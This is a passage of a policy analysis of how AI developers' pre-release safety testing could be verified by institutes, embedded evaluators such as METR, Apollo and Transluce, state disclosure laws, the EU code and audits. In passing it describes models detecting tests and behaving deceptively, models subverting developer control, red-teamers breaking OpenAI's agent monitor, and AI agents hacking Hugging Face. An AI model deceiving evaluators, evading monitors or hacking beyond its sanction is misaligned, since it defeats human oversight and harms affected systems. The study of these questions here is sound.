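In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who could read it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### What a rival can learn from an institute

An institute can confirm when it received a model, which tests it ran and how many tokens it allowed. It would need the developer's records to confirm the same details about the developer's tests, and neither the NIST announcements nor the executive order requires a developer to provide those records.

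Comparing the institute's results with the developer's can indirectly reveal shallow testing. If the institute lets the model use many more tokens and finds far greater hacking ability, as AISI's research suggests it could, the developer's testing was probably shallow. This works only if the institute tests more deeply than the developer, on similar tasks and a similar version of the model. A rival would also need to see both sets of results, and the American hacking benchmarks are classified.

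The order allows officials to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". If officials used this to tell one developer how well another's model can hack, they might encourage the risk-taking that Armstrong and colleagues' racing model predicts. Publishing dates, token limits and a list of completed tests would reassure a rival more and reveal less, but the order does not provide for this.

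Government testing could lead a developer to test less. A company that expects experts from several agencies to look for hacking ability might drop some of its own hacking tests. Its rivals would hear that the government had tested the model and might be reassured, even though total testing had stayed the same or fallen. There is no evidence that any company has done this. Anthropic, for example, has promised staff and computing power to support the government's tests.

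A foreign rival has further reasons for doubt. NIST lists a clear view of "the state of international AI competition" among the benefits of CAISI's agreements, so CAISI isn't neutral between American and foreign companies. Its leadership can also change quickly. Axios reported that Collin Burns, who came from Anthropic, was pushed out as director after four days. If CAISI cleared an American model, a Chinese official would have to trust a competing government's agency about tests the official couldn't see.

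### Sharing between institutes

Institutes could narrow the gap by giving each other their results. AISI did so with the American institute in June 2024. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* records that it had announced a partnership with Canada's institute that spring. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of institutes, whose founding members included Japan, Singapore and the European Union. The network's first joint exercise used Llama 3.1, which Meta had already released with public weights. Exercises like this help institutes agree on methods, which they would need to do before relying on each other's findings. Members can't learn from them how much testing a company did before release.

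Even the British and American institutes may now find sharing harder. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner under the American framework. In October Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI would lose the early access that made the 2024 tests possible.

China was not a founding member of the network. Its nearest counterpart to AISI and CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several research bodies launched in early 2025. The association has no publicly known arrangement to exchange pre-release results with either institute.

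CAISI has tested Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. It didn't need China's help because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Those tests could not show how much testing DeepSeek had done. The leading American models are closed, so Chinese testers depend on whatever access they can buy after release.

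## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A government institute that receives a model shortly before release sees little of how the company tested it, because the records of those tests are inside the company. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let evaluators from outside organisations work in their offices. These embedded evaluators ideally have access close to an employee's.

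### Why testing the final checkpoint was not enough

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model's final checkpoint shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, explained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why this is not enough. Such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem began much earlier in development. While only the company's staff can use a model, it may already be able to run on the company's computers without permission or tamper with its successor's training. Much also depends on practices that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether the company monitors every use of it and how staff respond to an alarm.

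The third problem is that models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in every test and then behave differently in use. It proposed letting outside evaluators study the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

Apollo was concerned about danger rather than cheating, but its argument also affects what a rival should look for. If much of the useful testing happens during training, a company could drop most of that testing and keep its usual three weeks of tests before release, so the dates around the release would look the same.

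In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied the idea to competition by proposing that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", meaning promises to limit how fast a company develops stronger models. He cited the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Under the proposal, Anthropic would give evaluators this access whether or not its competitors did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the essay's central passage and then attacks it.

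The researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks people are talking about verification before the science is ready. Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make standardised safety claims that somebody could show to be true or false. Good scores on tests of a model's behaviour may only mean that training taught the model to game those tests.

This objection is much weaker against claims about testing effort than against claims about risk. An evaluator can use logs to check a claim such as "We ran these 40 tests on this checkpoint between 3 and 24 May, with 50 million tokens per task," even if nobody can turn the results into a probability of disaster. But the company must first make the claim in enough detail to verify.

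### The terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

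METR's six-person team received company hardware and workspace, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). The French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. METR can therefore publish an unwelcome conclusion, but perhaps without the evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader.

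Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead Accenture's side of the work, which includes attacking models' safeguards and assessing the models' behaviour.

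Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no cash from Anthropic. Accenture is less clearly independent, because it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI and has announced a large joint investment with Anthropic, the company it will evaluate. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

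### What METR could publish

METR had been working inside Anthropic for two months when the company made its October announcement. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the arrangement. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

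Readers can't check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. It also added a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

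Redactions had mattered much less a few months earlier. When METR examined four companies' internal models in February and March, it reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The later study was directly about the speed of research, which is what a competitor would most like to know. Redactions might matter less in a study of testing effort, because a list of completed tests reveals fewer research secrets.

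Access to private documents let METR catch a difference that outsiders could not have seen. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but "about two" would have told readers more. An evaluator could likewise compare a system card with the company's internal test records and notice if "we tested extensively" referred to one short run.

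METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report that covers the risks of AI doing AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, which was too late to help a competitor deciding in July whether to shorten its own tests.

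The most relevant episode for a rival is a check that METR never finished. The original plan included an examination of how Anthropic divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would not have measured pre-deployment evaluation separately, but it would have come closer than anything else in the study to counting the chip-hours a company uses for safety. METR could tell the public that Anthropic had dropped the check, but it had no power to continue it.

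### Dates that could reveal a short test

METR's report on research speed also gives the dates when Anthropic's staff could first use each internal model. Outsiders normally learn only the release date, so these dates let them measure the time between internal use and release. That interval doesn't show how long testing lasted, because the model staff first used may differ from the one customers got.

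Suppose a company's staff start using a model on 1 March while training continues. The company finishes the final checkpoint on 10 April, gives it to outside testers on 14 April and releases it on 24 April. The final checkpoint existed for only 14 days before release, and the outside testers had it for 10 of them. A rival that knows only the 1 March and 24 April dates might think the company had 54 days for testing.

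An embedded evaluator could record the two missing dates, along with when each group of tests began and ended and the hash of the file used in each. None of this requires reading the weights or publishing any test results.

OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before its staff can use a model. An evaluator who knew when OpenAI saved the relevant checkpoint and when it first allowed staff to use the model could work out the maximum time available for evaluating that checkpoint.

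Such a record would be most informative if it covered several models from one company. If the gap between final checkpoint and release fell from 14 days to 6 while the list of tests stayed the same, the evaluator could ask whether the company had automated some tests or dropped the slow ones. A rival would learn much less from comparing a 6-day gap at one company with a 14-day gap at another, since the two may test quite differently.

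Dates also reveal how far ahead a company is. If OpenAI learned that Anthropic's staff had been using a much stronger model since March, it might hurry, as the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model do when a competitor is close. The evaluator could avoid this by waiting until after release and publishing only the length of each interval. It could reveal even less by confirming only that each interval was longer than an agreed minimum.

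### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles for outside assessors that the company published ten days later. The principles rely on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately, based on specific claims that evidence can test.

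OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence in its safety cases is sound and whether staff kept to the conditions. The second check could expose shortened testing. If a safety case requires twelve tests before staff may use a model, an assessor can look for twelve sets of results. The principles also give a company time to fix problems before assessors publish, and let it ask for redactions.

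In November OpenAI reached agreements with four organisations, which it listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published much of what they had agreed to. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff, from October 2026 | Six staff for four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
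| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and test results | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many past transcripts |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; findings from staff conversations need its formal confirmation or independent evidence | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about models used only internally |

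Transluce's project is the closest of these to what a rival wants, because it examines the developer's own tests. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will see safety-case documents and transcripts from earlier evaluation runs. The transcripts could show how many times OpenAI ran a test and how long it let the model work. But OpenAI selects the evaluations, so Transluce may be unable to tell whether OpenAI ran or skipped others. Transluce can ask for more and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

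Transluce calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing and must approve the people Transluce sends. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, as well as OpenAI's executives, sees the unredacted findings. Competitors learn nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to react to what competitors develop as well as to what they release.

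Apollo will investigate four claims, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will look for signs that training rewards a model for subverting its developers' control, that hard tests can provoke such subversion, and that subversion has happened during internal use. It will also check whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind the subversion. Apollo plans two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

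METR's first project at OpenAI concerns the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI says METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access and looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. A rival would learn little from it about how thoroughly OpenAI tests its models.

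Much of the criticism concerned conversations with staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" and complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards for this kind of work yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

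These restrictions would matter a great deal in a case like o3's, where people who knew the work complained about short testing. Suppose an approved employee mentions to Apollo that a team skipped a biology test to meet a launch date. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A careful reader would become suspicious but might not know what OpenAI had declined to confirm.

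Short visits also don't let evaluators check what a company does after they leave. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified the fixes. A company could also restore a missing safety test during a visit and drop it again afterward.

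Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to set it up, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI instead presented it as fulfilling the White House accord, voluntary commitments that several companies signed in September.

### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in an essay that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic. The essay appeared in September, before Anthropic announced its terms, and most of its factual premises come from public statements, including METR's own.

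METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify an auditor with ties this close. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, supported the organisation that METR grew out of. Coefficient Giving's former head now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges also estimates that the tokens METR accepts from AI companies are worth millions of dollars.

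METR's later disclosures confirm the problem and show how METR handles it. During the study of research speed, one team member discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR reported this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. METR also said it used Anthropic's free tokens mostly for data analysis. Disclosure lets readers take such conflicts into account but doesn't remove them. An evaluator who might want to work at Anthropic has a reason to judge the company gently, even without an offer.

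METR's published judgments are better evidence of its independence. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the staff survey it relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold and complained about the redactions. It did this while acknowledging that it could lose access in future because of such criticism. So METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic over its reasoning and evidence, but nobody has yet seen what it would do with a finding that could stop a profitable release.

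Gyges also argues that METR is too small. It had about 35 employees in September, few of whom tested models, while Anthropic had thousands. This seems right for watching a whole company, but confirming that Anthropic ran an agreed list of tests is a much narrower job. The research-speed study took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. If checking the tests on one model took as much work, METR's six embedded staff could finish in under five weeks. That is feasible but longer than the 15 days METR had for o3, so they would have to start well before the final checkpoint was ready. METR can also afford to grow, since its list of *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million over six months.

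Nothing in the published terms answers Gyges's point about power. A bank can't remove its supervisors, because they work for the government and the law requires the bank to accept them. Anthropic can end METR's access, and the abandoned check on computing shows that it can narrow an investigation already under way. The right to publish offers some protection, since competitors would notice if METR announced that it had lost access. But Anthropic could also decline to renew an arrangement or narrow its scope a little each time, and competitors would find those changes harder to interpret. Amodei's comparison with banking is therefore much more accurate about what embedded evaluators can see than about what they can enforce.

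### What a competitor would learn

OpenAI can learn from METR's November publications that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but not which tests Anthropic ran before a particular release, how many chip-hours they took or whether they used the final checkpoint. METR's main published finding concerns a competitor's capability and may make OpenAI hurry. The abandoned check would have provided some evidence about Anthropic's precautions.

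This is a result of the questions METR and Anthropic chose, since METR was not trying to measure testing effort. Apollo Research describes a better approach, in which an independent party reads the sensitive records and reports only the conclusion. The evaluator could tell a competitor that Anthropic had completed every test on an agreed list, using the file it later released, over at least an agreed number of days. Such a statement would reveal almost nothing that Anthropic needs to keep secret. No embedded evaluator has published a statement like this, and neither company has announced an agreement that calls for one.

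A competitor would have some grounds for trusting such a statement from METR, because METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company can judge from its own experience how thoroughly METR investigates and how it reacts to pressure. Apollo stresses that this kind of evaluation works only if it becomes normal across developers, because a single cooperative company can't support the necessary expertise. Wide adoption also matters because Anthropic has little to gain from proving to OpenAI that it is careful if OpenAI proves nothing in return. At present, evaluators have narrower access at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

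The statement would be more reliable if a company quietly cut corners than if it organised a deception. A team that skips tests under deadline pressure leaves gaps in the logs, and some of its members will probably mention it to an evaluator working nearby. A company intent on deception could prepare false logs and steer evaluators away from the staff who knew, especially if it approved every contact in advance. A Chinese developer would have even more reason to doubt the statement, because it would come from a Californian non-profit that depends on American companies for access.

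Using the same evaluator at competing companies also concentrates their secrets in one small organisation. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but its staff have since begun working inside Anthropic with nearly as much access as the company's own risk team.

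## Disclosure laws, the White House accord and independent audits

Anthropic can end METR's access, but a law can force a developer to disclose its testing. California and New York have passed such laws, and the European Union has a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with its AI Act. Even after reading everything developers publish under these rules, a rival would struggle to tell whether one of them had shortened its testing.

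### What California and New York require

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident, such as a biological attack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

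When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card satisfies this requirement. The only date the card must include is the release date, which is already public. It can leave out when testing began, how many tokens the tests used and which checkpoint the testers had.

Whether shortened testing breaks the law depends on what the developer has promised. If the developer promised in its framework to test every model for four weeks, stopping after two is a violation, but if it promised only "appropriate" testing, two weeks may be fine. A developer can also change its promise, and it then has 30 days to publish the revised framework and its reasons for the change. It could drop the four-week rule on 1 March, release a hastily tested model on 10 March and tell the public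 on 31 March.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as an arrangement in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The report says one of the choices California faces in putting the law into practice is how detailed the frameworks should be. This may be the most important choice for a rival worried about shortened testing.

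SB 53 also covers models that only a company's own staff use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. These summaries are confidential. Neither California nor New York requires a testing report for a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable it is.

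New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the same summaries at release. Frameworks must describe a company's practices "in detail", a phrase missing from California's version. Developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office, but it covers owners and contact people, not tests. The office's power to make rules is more promising. The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office sits within the Department of Financial Services, which has long experience of supervising banks. The office can consider additional reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask for testing dates, token limits and file hashes without a new act.

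California and New York both considered compulsory audits and dropped them. A mid-2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act as first signed also required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version dropped the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A yearly audit might have discouraged developers from breaking their own rules, but it would often have come months too late to help a rival decide whether to shorten its own tests.

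### The European code and its 20 working days

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires much more of developers that sign it. For each model that poses systemic risks, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The report contains all the relevant test results, how the developer ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The developer must also describe the access, time, computing, staff and other resources that its own testers and outside evaluators received, so the report is very close to a filing on testing effort.

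The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate time for evaluators to design, debug, run and analyse their tests for most risks and methods. The same standard applies to outside evaluators. METR had 15 days with o3, which would have been a week too short if those were working days, though OpenAI released o3 before the code existed. Because the figure is only an example, a developer that allowed 10 days could argue that its methods needed no more.

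A developer can skip outside evaluators in two situations. One is when the new model is similar to or safer than a model that has already passed a full assessment or that came out before the code. The other is when the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, in which case it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, but the AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith send it up to 15 business days later. The developer must still supply an interim version by the release. The interim version has to justify the release but can omit the test records. Officials might therefore not learn until three weeks after a release that the evaluators had only five days to test the model.

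Rivals might not learn that a competitor shortened its testing. Developers send their full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only when these are needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The same guide says that signatories must keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, which would help a later investigation. Outside experts may be able to start an investigation, since a formal alert about a model from a 60-member scientific panel activates the Commission's investigative powers (The Next Web, 2026). But the alert requires a concrete EU-wide risk, and a suspicion that a developer tested too briefly might not qualify.

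| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about tests | Summaries of assessments and results; extent of outside involvement | The same | All relevant results, methods and sample outputs; resources given to evaluators |
| Who receives it | The public | The public | The AI Office; the public gets summaries when needed |
| When | By release | By release | By release, or up to 15 business days later with the AI Office's agreement |
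| Minimum time for evaluators | None | None | None that binds; 20 business days as an example |

### Penalties and the first lawsuit

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that broke its framework, misdescribed its testing and published a deficient report could owe $3 million in California and $7 million in New York, if each counted as one violation in each state. The early release in the earlier example brings in $400 million, so a combined fine of $10 million would not deter the developer even if detection were certain.

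California's legislature cut its maximum penalty from $10 million, according to its analysis of the last amendments. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under the old limits, the same three violations would have cost up to $100 million, still only a quarter of the gain.

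Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of a model developer's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million. If it gained $400 million by shortening its tests, the expected fine would exceed the gain when the chance of detection was above two thirds. This assumes the Commission would impose the maximum fine, which seems unlikely if the testing period the company cut short was given only as an example.

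California relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and nuisance law. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called that a mistake. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is generally reportable only if someone dies or is injured.

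Two of the state's allegations would matter in a case about shortened testing: that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies, and that it obstructed the investigation. The state served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In its complaint, the state says that seven weeks later OpenAI had produced only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. No court has yet ruled on any of this. But a rival can't expect an answer before its own next release if even a state with subpoena powers can wait seven weeks for records.

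Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without outside verification, officials might enforce SB 53 only in egregious cases. That seems right, since a shortened test leaves no victim to complain and someone has to look for it.

The lawsuit could also discourage testing as a side effect. The state objects to OpenAI testing dangerous models in an environment they could escape from. A developer could respond by building a more secure environment or, more cheaply, by running fewer dangerous tests. Penalties for careless testing need to come with a minimum testing requirement, or they may reward developers that test less.

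### Auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The accord's four commitments had no dates. In early December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets them out.

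By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim for an independent board committee to meet by that date to review compliance.

The commitments are voluntary, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, release three models in the spring and receive the first report in the summer without missing a deadline. The auditors are also due a month before the standards. Each company can write its own internal standards, so a rival would need to see both sets to know whether two clean audits were equivalent.

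None of the listed commitments covers how long testing should take or who will see an auditor's report. They could still help, because an auditor already under contract could look into a question about testing as soon as someone raises it.

### Four levels of assurance

How much a rival should trust an audit depends on what the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. Its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of the people recommending audits might later be paid to carry them out.

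- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly speak about one particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information and makes them less dependent on the company's word. They look at risks across the company as well as in a single model. The leading developers should aim for this soon, in the paper's view.
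- AAL-3 would leave still fewer of the company's statements untested and take in more of its systems and decisions. It isn't yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4 isn't feasible yet either. At this level auditors could rule out deception by the company on any matter that would affect their conclusions.

Auditors below AAL-4 may well catch a company that lies, but they can't guarantee it. A company that wants to know whether a competitor's staff skipped tests under deadline pressure could get a useful answer from an AAL-2 audit, but a government that suspects another government of helping to forge the records would need AAL-4.

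### Auditing the claim "we did not cut testing for this release"

As stated, the claim that a company has not shortened its safety testing is too vague to audit. Suppose a company ran 40 tests on its last model over 24 days, using 50,000 chip-hours, and ran the same 40 tests on its new model over 12 days, using 100,000 chip-hours. The time halved but the computing doubled, so the company could defend saying either that it had shortened its testing or that it had not.

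An auditor would first need the company to commit to a more exact claim. For instance, the company could state that, compared with the last release, it dropped no test, lowered no token limit, and gave no outside tester fewer working days or shallower access, and that it ran its final tests on the file it released. The company could still meet all these conditions while weakening its testing by keeping an old token limit for a newer model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria instead of only checking the company's, and an auditor could use this role to require that token limits rise with each model.

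To check the more exact claim, the auditor would need these records for both releases:

- the test plans, with the date of every edit, to reveal tests that somebody deleted before they ran;
- the log of each test run, with its start and end times, token count, number of attempts and the hash of the checkpoint;
- the hash of the released file and the time the company saved it;
- job records or bills from whoever operates the chips, to compare with the test logs;
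- staff assignments for the test teams, and payments to people who took part in trials;
- contracts with outside testers, and access logs showing when each first connected and how many requests it could send;
- the minutes of the decision to release, including any test that managers agreed to waive.

The auditor should also talk to the testers, because a test that nobody ever put in the plan leaves no gap in these records.

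At AAL-1, the company would select and hand over most of this material. The auditor could notice contradictions between it and the system card, but probably wouldn't notice a missing log. The auditor could therefore conclude at most that nothing it saw contradicts the claim.

At AAL-2 the auditor could choose which records to inspect. Suppose the company planned 40 tests and secretly skipped three. If the auditor picks 10 of the 40 at random and asks for the raw logs, it has a 59% chance of picking at least one skipped test. If it picks 20, the chance is 88%. In the earlier example, where getting caught costs $1 billion, any chance above 40% was enough to deter cheating. The calculation assumes that the company can't produce a convincing fake log at short notice, so the bills and job records matter because they usually come from different people than the test results do.

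AAL-3 auditors would presumably trace every job and every decision instead of a sample. To reach AAL-4, they would have to rule out a complete second set of records, with forged logs, matching bills and coached staff. That would require evidence the company cannot fabricate.

The paper's list of what auditors should see includes how a company divides up its computing. Anthropic dropped a check on the same subject during METR's study, so companies may resist AAL-2 over the records that would help most. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only a few members of the audit team read such material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Another option is to have an AI system summarise records too sensitive to share directly.

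Audits can also go out of date. According to the paper, a correct finding about an AI system may mislead people within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models. A finding about past testing lasts longer because the testing is over, but it applies only to the file the auditor checked. A substantial update a month later would need a new audit.

### A shared industry body

If each company hires its own auditor, its rivals have to judge six or more auditors that use different methods. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single American-led standards body instead. By September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

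Hassabis takes as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers generally have to join it to deal with the public. Their fees fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules.

A similar body could let AI developers check each other without exchanging secrets. Each would give the body its test plan, logs and file hashes in a common format. The body's staff would compare them with an agreed minimum and tell the other members only whether the developer had met it. Because every member would do the same, each would learn the others' results in return for its own disclosure.

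The body that the companies were discussing would test models itself. If it ran the same tests on every member's final checkpoint, rivals would know that each model had received at least those tests. They still wouldn't know what other testing its developer had done, and a developer might cut its own testing back to the common minimum.

Elon Musk has suggested a more direct arrangement in which companies, including three or four of the leading Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. This would include Chinese developers, which an American-led body is likely to leave out. But it would also show each company how capable its competitors' unreleased models are, and such knowledge encourages risk-taking in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model. A company might also exaggerate the faults it found in a competitor's model to delay its release.

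Whoever pays for the auditing body may influence it. Brundage and colleagues want new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. The Next Web complained in September that in the only large worked example of an outside evaluation, the company being evaluated also paid for the work and supplied the AI tool that the investigators used.

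New York's RAISE Act offers a partial answer by charging large developers a share of the cost of the state's oversight. If six companies each paid $10 million a year to a shared body, no single company could punish it for an unwelcome finding by withholding money, but all six together could unless a law made the payments compulsory.

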